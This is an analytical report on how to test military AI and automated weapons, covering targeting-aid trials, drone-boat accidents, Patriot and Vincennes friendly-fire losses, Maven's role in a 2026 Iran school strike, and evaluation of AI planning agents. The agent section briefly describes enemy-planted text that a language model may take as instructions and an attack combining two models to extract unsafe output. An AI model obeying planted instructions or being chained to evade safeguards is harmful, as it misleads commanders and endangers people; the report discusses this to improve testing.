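The Army's next goal is for units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 people made them all and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Counting decisions during an exercise would not show how many were good. Evaluators would also have to plant objects that nobody should strike, such as ambulances, and count how many the cell approved for a strike.

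During Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Short laboratory tests rarely produce this kind of evidence. It suggests that at least some crews recognized when the aid was failing, but it does not show how often they failed to notice.

### Drone boats that went wrong

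In July 2025, the US Navy held a test off California meant to show off the best autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, also describes a test some weeks earlier in which a BlackSea drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but was rescued.

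A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error as well as software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. If so, it would be wrong to score the accidents simply as failures of a boat or of an algorithm. Each part might have passed its own tests. After the later accident, the Defense Innovation Unit suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

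That April, the Navy office buying the boats had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels and called it a major step forward. The later accidents are compatible with that success, because software that works in one demonstration can still fail in other runs. A single good run or collision doesn't show how often it fails.

Another Navy trial went wrong in May 2025, when more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software did not follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. Personnel spent the night towing the boats to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss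 of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration, according to a passage of the investigation in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Stopping may have been the safest response to a fault, but in a battle it would have left the boats drifting within reach of the enemy.

In a blog post responding to this and other reports of failures, Anduril wrote "We do fail … a lot" and argued that engineers learn from failures in testing. This is a good defense of a development test, because a maker that never sees a failure is probably testing under conditions that are too easy. But that argument does not address the sailors' complaint, which was about safety and what the company had told them.

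After Reuters reported two crashes of Altius drones in Air Force tests, a company spokesperson called such incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said the Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours (DroneXL, 2025). The hours alone are weak evidence of reliability, because the crash rate over 2,000 hours would be one per 1,000 hours if there were two crashes and one per 100 if there were 20. Reuters could not find out how many test flights had failed, and the company did not give a success rate.

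### Demonstration, experiment and operational test

These events differ in purpose, and so in what a good result means.

| | Demonstration | Experiment | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the system do this at all? | What difference does the system make? | Can ordinary units accomplish their mission with it? |
| Conditions | Organizers may choose favorable ones | The same with and without the system | As close to combat as possible |
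| Software | Engineers may adjust it at any time | Stays the same during the comparison | The version that units would receive |
| Users | Often selected or coached | Assigned to conditions at random | Typical of the units that would use it |
| Result | An example of success or failure | An estimate of an effect | A judgement of effectiveness and suitability |

Events often mix these purposes. DASH resembles an experiment because it has a baseline without software. But during the second trial, DefenseScoop's reporter saw programmers sitting next to battle managers and changing their tools between 45-minute runs. Some companies also ran through the simulation themselves while airmen instructed them. This is a sensible way to develop software, but the final result then applies only to a tool used with its developers on hand.

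Official language obscures the difference. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* calls the second trial an experiment, mentions its "final demonstrations", and quotes one officer on its "rigorous testing" and another saying it had "proved" that human-machine teaming was no longer theoretical. Claude's remarks about unworkable plans came within days of that announcement. After MASH, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis was still under way, but also that the trial validated the potential of human-machine teaming. Probasco likewise describes the Scarlet Dragon exercises as operational tests within a development cycle, although the developers were there to change the software.

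The distinction between demonstrations, experiments and tests blurs partly because a single event can serve several purposes. DASH helps the Air Force write requirements for future software, gives companies access to users and shows senior leaders that the programme is making progress. A demonstration is enough to show progress, but its figures can mislead if someone later cites them as if they came from a test of whether to field the system. The word "experiment" also suits organizers because it sounds scientific without committing them to a pass mark.

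### What a fair comparison would need

An evaluator who wants to know how much a planning aid helps can keep the real staffs and the time pressure of an exercise and still control the comparison. The order of work is the easiest thing to fix. In an invented example, a crew without the aid needs 20 minutes for scenario A. The aid saves 6 minutes, practice saves 4 in the second session, and scenario B happens to be 3 minutes easier. Half the crews, chosen at random, start without the aid and half start with it:

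| Crews | Scenario A, first | Scenario B, second | Apparent saving from the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start without the aid | 20 minutes without | 7 minutes with | 13 minutes |
| Start with the aid | 14 minutes with | 13 minutes without | −1 minute |

A trial that used only the first order, as DASH did in April 2025, would produce an estimate more than twice the aid's real effect. Averaging the two rows gives the correct figure, 6 minutes. Practice and the easier scenario cancel out because each helps the aided crews in one row and the unaided crews in the other.

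The averaging fails if what crews learn from the aid carries over to their unaided session, as it did with the biased AI in the laboratory. Some battle managers in the second DASH trial said the software had made them aware of ships and space systems they would not normally have considered. If a crew learned this from the software and then worked without it, the aid would look less useful than it is. The scenarios should still be as alike as possible in the number of targets, the time available and the specialist knowledge they require. Testers can check this beforehand by giving both scenarios to crews who will not take part in the trial.

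Graders who expect the AI to do well or badly may score its plans accordingly. Someone outside the trial should therefore copy every plan into the same format and remove the AI's explanations and other clues. Each crew should submit only one plan, since a list of 300 would reveal that the crew had used the AI. After grading, the graders can guess which plans were made with the AI's help. If half were, and the graders are right much more than half the time, the plans were not disguised well enough.

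The graders also need clear criteria, such as whether a plan includes enough fuel, a weapon that works in the weather and permission to use it. Testers can partly make up for the lack of an answer key by building in traps with known answers, such as cloud over a target that seems ideal for an infrared weapon. Running the finished plans in a simulation against a reacting enemy would add another check.

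Testers should time each crew from when the task arrives until the responsible person approves a plan, so that the measurement includes the time spent checking. All crews should receive the same prepared data, and testers should report separately how many hours the preparation took. The software must not change between the first crew and the last. Engineers should be in the room only if the unit would also have them in wartime. The crews should come from ordinary duty rosters, since volunteers may be unusually good with new software or keen for it to succeed.

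If the time saved varies between crews with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, such a trial would need about 16 crews to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true saving of 6 minutes. Detecting a saving of 3 minutes with the same chance would take nearly 60 crews. A trial with 16 crews needs 32 sessions, two per crew. These could fit into the second week of an event like DASH if several simulators ran at once and the programmers finished their changes in the first week.

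## What use in combat has shown

In combat, unlike in exercises, the enemy is trying to win and mistakes kill people. But the same battle is never fought both with and without a system, so combat records provide evidence about individual cases. They can show how a failure happened but seldom how often to expect it.

### Two friendly-fire losses in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units using Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. These shootdowns are among the best-documented failures of a partially automated weapon.

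Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system on and off for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Patriot works lower down, where objects are harder to tell apart, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

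The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried the object's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal, and got no reply. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

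The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and a poor picture of the airspace. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

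The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. Neither account defines the interval, so the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The difference matters for test design because a crew can make a radio call in a minute but can do little in 10 seconds except accept or reject what the screen shows.

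Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile's own seeker found the F/A-18. This is Hawley's account. According to Central Command's summary, as relayed by a press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, but in both versions headquarters accepted a false track.

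The standby rule was meant to give a person control over firing, and it did require a human to act before launch. It failed because the tactical director either did not know or did not remember what the order would set off. An evaluator who checked only for that requirement would have approved the rule.

### Who or what the inquiries blamed

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 loss, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and attributes it to hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

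Hawley's own analysis starts years earlier, when designers automated most of the engagement and left operators to handle whatever the software could not. The designers did not work out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Training then concentrated on drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

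The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, emphasized equipment more. It found that the main IFF mode had performed very poorly and that air defense systems did not share a common picture of the airspace. It also criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board noted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

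These explanations are compatible, but each calls for a different test. Technicians can find a faulty IFF set on the ground. Evaluators have to cut a battery's communications during an exercise to see what it does when isolated, and they have to plant errors to see whether a crew questions a false track.

### Four scores from one war

Patriot's record in 2003 looks excellent or poor depending on what the analyst divides by:

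| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles threatening defended areas that Patriot stopped | 8 confirmed and 1 probable, of 9 | 89–100% |
| Documented Iraqi launches that Patriot stopped | 9 of 23 | 39% |
| US Patriot engagements that hit allied aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% |

The first row supports the Defense Science Board's conclusion that missile defense was a substantial success. The count of 23 launches comes from an Army report that *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) uses to dispute the Army's claim of a perfect record. Using all 23 as the denominator is too harsh, since one of those missiles blew up by itself soon after launch. But the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several others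 fired at US forces and Kuwait.

The last two rows describe the same two losses. Patriot very rarely misidentified an aircraft as a missile, but friendly sorties outnumbered the missiles it engaged by more than 4,000 to 1, so its two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of its engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2 percent. As with the recognition model that looked for 100 targets among 10,000 objects, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common real targets are.

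### What earlier Patriot tests had found

Testing had revealed much of this before the war. Hawley's 2007 review of old reports found that Patriot had misclassified aircraft and missiles in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training left out the warnings about it. Officials assumed that operators would compensate, but no test had checked whether they could. Assessors had also seen the human problems but tended to dismiss them as training issues to fix later.

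The IFF problems were also known beforehand. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former chief of operational testing, said that joint tests had found problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board had seen the same poor performance in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

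The tests of the parts had worked, but no one had tested the assumption that linked them, which was that a crew would catch the software's mistakes. In an assurance case, this assumption would have been a sub-claim without evidence.

### The *Vincennes*, where the data were right

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many objects at once. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that Aegis worked as designed and its sensor data were accurate, but that the crew misinterpreted the data.

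Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout. An operator reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner was sending a civilian code. The operator had aimed the IFF query at the airport, and the query area did not follow the airliner automatically. Military aircraft also used the airport, so the code may have come from one on the ground. A sailor checked the airline schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

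In the last minute or so, another operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship and speeding up. The recorded data show that it was climbing, and the operator's own console would have shown this. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at his own console. The captain, who had less than a minute to decide, fired. A medical team later attributed the false reports to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack disregard data that do not fit.

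Two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, given everything else that pointed to an attack. The ship's systems recorded what the consoles showed but not how the captain weighed it, so the recordings can't resolve the disagreement.

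Patriot crews believed a wrong classification by the machine, while the crew of the *Vincennes* believed one another over a machine that was right. Training operators to be more skeptical of software might have helped the Patriot crews but not the *Vincennes* crew. Experiments on automation bias usually have the machine give wrong advice, so they would miss the *Vincennes* failure. To catch it, testers could have one crew member report something that contradicts the display and see whether anyone checks.

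The display also contributed, because Aegis could not show altitude in real time on the large screens that the captain used. After seeing a partial reconstruction, Crowe recommended adding an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigation had found the ship's training and readiness satisfactory, so ordinary readiness checks had not exposed this weakness.

The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, had warned that Aegis and Patriot would enter service before tests had fully shown what they could do in representative combat conditions, because testers lacked realistic jammers and aerial targets. In the month of the shootdown, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) reviewed tests of six weapon systems, including the version of Aegis for a new class of destroyer. It concluded that systems tended to perform better in operational tests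 than they were likely to in combat. This finding was about test methods in general and did not predict the errors aboard the *Vincennes*.

### Maven and Claude in the 2026 war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It also cites Pentagon data that put the whole campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

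These figures measure output and don't show how many proposed targets staff rejected, how many strikes hit what the planners believed was there, or how the campaign would have gone without the software. The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven are still those from 2024, in which it identified objects less accurately than human analysts.

The best-documented error happened on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school's site had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch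 and play markings. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into Maven still labeled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven's output included it as a recommended target for the first day.

The officials said that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in that data, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for such problems, and a person familiar with the work said they have caught some anomalies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, cutting Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these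 units reviewed the site before the strike.

Other reports put the blame elsewhere. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings to save time. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* stresses that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

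These accounts differ on whether Maven warned its users about old data. If it gave no warning, testers should have found out what its users wrongly expected of it. If warnings appeared and officials bypassed them, better detection of old data would not have helped. Nothing made public attributes the error to an output from Claude.

The evidence for each part of the story also varies in strength:

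- **Official statements.** The Pentagon says that the incident is still under investigation. In October its leaders intended to hold back the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to be public as of early December 2026.
- **Press reports.** The claim of over-reliance on AI comes from unnamed officials. Several newspapers carried it, but from the same Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.
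- **Independent findings.** A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day, in Lamerd, were war crimes, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. It said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target in Minab. The research group Airwars documented the names and ages of the dead, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

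The deaths and the building's visible history as a school are therefore well established, but Maven's part in the error is not. Nobody has published a systematic check of the other strikes, so this one documented error can't be used to estimate an error rate for all 13,000.

### Why speed and volume don't measure effectiveness

Suppose a staff working by hand approves 100 targets a day, and 1 is wrong. With software, it approves 1,000 a day, and 3 percent are wrong. Correct targets rise from 99 to 970 a day, and wrong ones from 1 to 30. If the staff had already picked the most important targets by hand, the additional 871 correct ones are worth less on average than the first 99, while the additional 29 errors are no less harmful than the first.

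Whether the software helped depends on what the strikes achieved, such as how many missiles the enemy could still launch a week later. A count of targets does not measure this, and it can rise when a campaign is going badly because the same sites need repeated strikes.

A faster targeting tool improves decisions only if commanders use some of the time it saves for checking, or if the delay itself was causing deaths. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Staff could have used the time saved to compare old and new satellite photos, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first day shortened the time for finalizing targets.

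### Disputed accounts from Gaza

Israel's target-recommendation systems raise the same questions, and there is even less agreement about the facts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a machine had raised the number of targets produced in Gaza from about 50 a year to 100 a day.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, which six unnamed intelligence officers said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, the military approved the system's output for wide use after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

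The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the dispute is about how officers used the system's lists, since the same software could serve as a harmless index in one unit and a list of people to kill in another. Records of how long officers spent reviewing names, what they consulted and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but none are public.

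The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret even if it is right. Applied to 37,000 names, it means that about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. It apparently describes how often other intelligence linked a marked person to a militant group, and that intelligence may itself be wrong. It does not count militants the system missed or bystanders killed in strikes. A strike on a correctly identified fighter at home can kill the whole family without changing the classifier's score.

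### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Operators fly small attack drones by video, usually over a radio link that the enemy can jam. On some Ukrainian drones, the operator selects a target on the screen and software steers the last part of the flight, so the attack can still succeed if the drone loses its link near the target. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

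The second pair of figures adds little to the first, because a success rate of 12 percent already means about eight drones per hit on average, and 75 percent means 1.3. A gain this large is plausible because jamming is a common cause of failure and the software deals with it directly. But the estimates don't come from a controlled trial, and the best crews may get the new drones first or save them for targets in the open.

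The hit rate also depends on whether it counts every drone launched or only those that attempt an attack. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 crash or lose their link before the operator can select a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The software succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts, but only 45 percent of the drones launched hit a target. The first figure is useful to a developer, while a commander deciding how many drones to order needs the second, along with the share of hits that disable a vehicle.

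### What combat records leave out

A crew's log contains the objects that the software flagged and the crew attacked, but rarely those that both missed. Suppose a targeting aid flags 100 objects and 80 turn out to be enemy vehicles. The log would look the same whether the aid missed 10 other vehicles, and so found 89 percent of them, or missed 80 and found only half.

It is often hard to establish what was at the target of a strike, because the enemy controls the ground or removes the wreckage, and the people who chose the target may also be the ones who assess the strike. In Minab, the missiles hit the site that the planners had selected, so a database that scored strikes by whether the weapon reached its aim point would have recorded two successes.

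Units also keep using what seems to work. Suppose a detection aid finds 90 percent of vehicles in open country and 50 percent in woodland. If equal numbers of units use it in each, the average is 70 percent. If the woodland units then stop using it, the average in later reports rises to 90 percent, although the software has not improved.

Apparent success can mislead a whole army. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, though there were anecdotal reports of close calls, and Hawley describes how self-congratulation afterwards led to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. One war without such losses was weak evidence that the system was safe. If a system shoots down an average of two friendly aircraft per war, and the losses occur independently, about one war in seven will pass without any.

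### The case for combat as a test

Defenders of learning from combat can fairly argue that every other method misses something important. GAO's finding that operational tests looked too favorable supports them, as does a more recent Aegis case. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the Navy's investigation that the ship's IFF system was failing and the sailors on watch did not know it. The Navy then discovered that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. Sustained combat led to a fix that years of tests and peacetime sailing had not produced.

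The investigation still concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available. It also found that the *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group. A training exercise could have exposed that weakness without risking anyone's life.

Tests had already found Patriot's misclassifications. Combat added pressure to act on those findings, but not enough. Similar friendly-fire incidents occurred in a 2006 test of upgraded software, and the request to release the upgrade mostly left out the human problems, according to Hawley. In 2017 such incidents still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

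Combat is therefore better at revealing unknown kinds of failure than at measuring how common they are. Better records would help with both. The *Vincennes* investigators could contradict the crew's honest recollections because the ship had recorded its sensor data and its operators' console actions. A modern targeting aid could keep a fuller record:

- every object the software examined, including those it did not flag, with the versions of the software and data in use
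- the age and source of the intelligence behind each target
- what the operator saw, for how long, and whether they accepted, changed or rejected the output
- any warnings, and who overrode them
- near misses, and the hours or sorties during which an error could have occurred
- what was at the site, as judged later by people who had no part in the strike

Analysts would also have to search a random sample of the areas where the software found nothing to estimate how many targets it missed. They would need a random sample of all strikes to estimate how many were mistakes, because news reports mostly cover the worst ones. If independent reviewers examined such a sample of 299 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran and found no mistaken target, they could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent, which could still mean nearly 130 mistaken strikes.

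## Whether existing test methods work for AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. For example, an agent planning a fuel convoy might look up stocks in a logistics database, find that one figure is old, query another system and revise the route. Testers have to assess the whole series of steps, but most methods for testing AI models assess a single output.

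On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options within seconds. Its first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents will not select or strike targets autonomously. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but gives no methods, criteria or dates. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational tests doesn't supply the missing methods or criteria, because it excludes generative AI.

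Troops are also building their own agents. All three million Department of War personnel can use a tool called Agent Designer to make agents without writing code and share them with their teams for immediate use, according to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge.

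### Eight assumptions behind military tests

In August 2026, Richard, Frase and colleagues published a review of whether established test methods can support such promises, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 documents and extracted 240 test practices, such as methods, metrics and required procedures. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They then worked out what the practices take for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions in four groups:

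| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| They can specify the system | Its possible behavior falls into classes that they can sample |
| | They know its inputs when they design the test |
| | The tools, databases and other systems it connects to are fixed before fielding |
| It stays stable | Repeated trials are independent draws from the same process |
| | Results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system |
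| | Its objective stays the same |
| They can test its parts separately | A part behaves in the whole system much as it did alone |
| People can supervise it | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to step in |

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight. The test data may still be accurate, but an assurance case's argument that they apply in the field no longer holds. A programme could therefore complete every required test and still not know how its agent will behave in an operation.

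### A planning agent in each of the four groups

In one of the review's scenarios, an agent receives a campaign objective and proposes courses of action over a long planning cycle. Details below that are not from the review are invented.

When an AI agent chooses its own sources, it is hard to specify the test. Suppose testers compare the agent's plans in clear and stormy weather. In the storm runs, the agent also consults a second, outdated logistics database, and its plans get worse. The testers can't tell whether the weather or the database made the plans worse. The sources may also contain text that an enemy has planted. A language model can mistake such text for an instruction, so checking the format of incoming data is not enough.

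Sorting the agent's actions into classes is difficult too. The review's example is a pair of orders that each reassign one unit. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classed both as "unit reassignments" and sampled only one might never see the dangerous order.

An agent's memory can change its behavior after testing, which undermines **stability**. Suppose that in its first week the agent infers from a blurred photograph that a bridge can't carry tanks, and stores this as a fact. Five weeks later, its plans still avoid the bridge. The model and software are the versions that passed the test, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the memory would restore the tested condition, but the staff would lose the planning history that made the agent useful. The agent also reorders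 its priorities as events unfold, and an observer may not be able to tell whether it is responding sensibly to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent.

Even with the same memory and inputs, an AI agent can take different steps each time it runs. Two staffs that give it the same problem may get different plans even if neither has made a mistake. Testers therefore need to know how much the plans vary, as well as whether a given plan is good.

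Delegation makes it risky to test the parts separately, because some faults appear only when the agent combines its subagents' work. The agent passes work to subagents that plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. If one schedules the attack for day three and another delivers the fuel on day five, each plan may be sound by itself, but the two don't work together. The review cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models that complied less than 3 percent of the time individually. The attacker was trying to cause this, so the figure doesn't indicate how often ordinary delegation fails, but the experiment shows that models that are usually safe individually can produce unsafe output when combined.

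Supervision depends on an officer who approves the plans. The agent determines how quickly plans arrive, so the officer has the least time to review each one when the battle is busiest. A high approval rate could mean that the plans are good or that the officer has stopped reading them. Evaluators could plant errors to find out which, as they can with recognition aids, but an agent's error may be hard to find because it occurs in one step of a long log. Richard and colleagues identify this problem but do not assess solutions, because that would require experiments with operators and a measured baseline for the agent's behavior.

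### How small errors build up over a chain

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*:

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest chain it can complete with probability *s* is about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. For a 95 percent chance of a flawless plan, an agent with a 1 percent error rate can take only 5 steps, while one with a 0.1 percent error rate can take 51. An improvement too small to notice in a test of single steps can therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete.

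The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Real chains can do better or worse than it predicts. Suppose half the planning problems are easy and the agent makes no errors on them, but it makes errors in 2 percent of steps on the other half. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but 68 percent of 50-step chains are free of errors, compared with 61 percent under the formula. If the agent makes errors in 1 percent of steps but corrects four out of five before they do harm, about 90 percent of 50-step chains finish with no uncorrected errors.

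Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, and inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were on later turns. Making the models larger did not solve this, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the average error rate at step *t* as *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t*−1), where *q* is the error rate at a step with no earlier errors and *c* is the amount each earlier error adds to the rate at every later step. With invented values of 1 percent for *q* and 3 percentage points for *c*, a 50-step chain has a 61 percent chance of being flawless. This is the same as if errors were independent, because the rate rises only after a first error. But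 chains with errors contain nearly three on average, compared with 1.3 if errors were independent. This difference matters to an officer who has to repair the plan, but a score that counts only flawless runs would not show it.

Today's leading models generally reason before answering, so this effect may be weak in new agents. The false belief about the bridge is a different problem, because an agent can reason carefully from a false entry in its memory and still be wrong. Testers can check for this problem by planting a false entry and counting how many later steps rely on it.

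### How much agents vary between runs

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose agent A always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, while agent B has an 80 percent chance of success at every task. Staff can learn which tasks not to give A, but B may fail at any task and has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding at the same task five times in a row.

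*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two civilian benchmarks. Consistency stayed low, and reliability improved much less than accuracy. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Two officers who phrase the same order differently could therefore get plans of different quality.

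A newer model did much better on routine work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks and never got full credit on six, which makes it much more like agent A than agent B.

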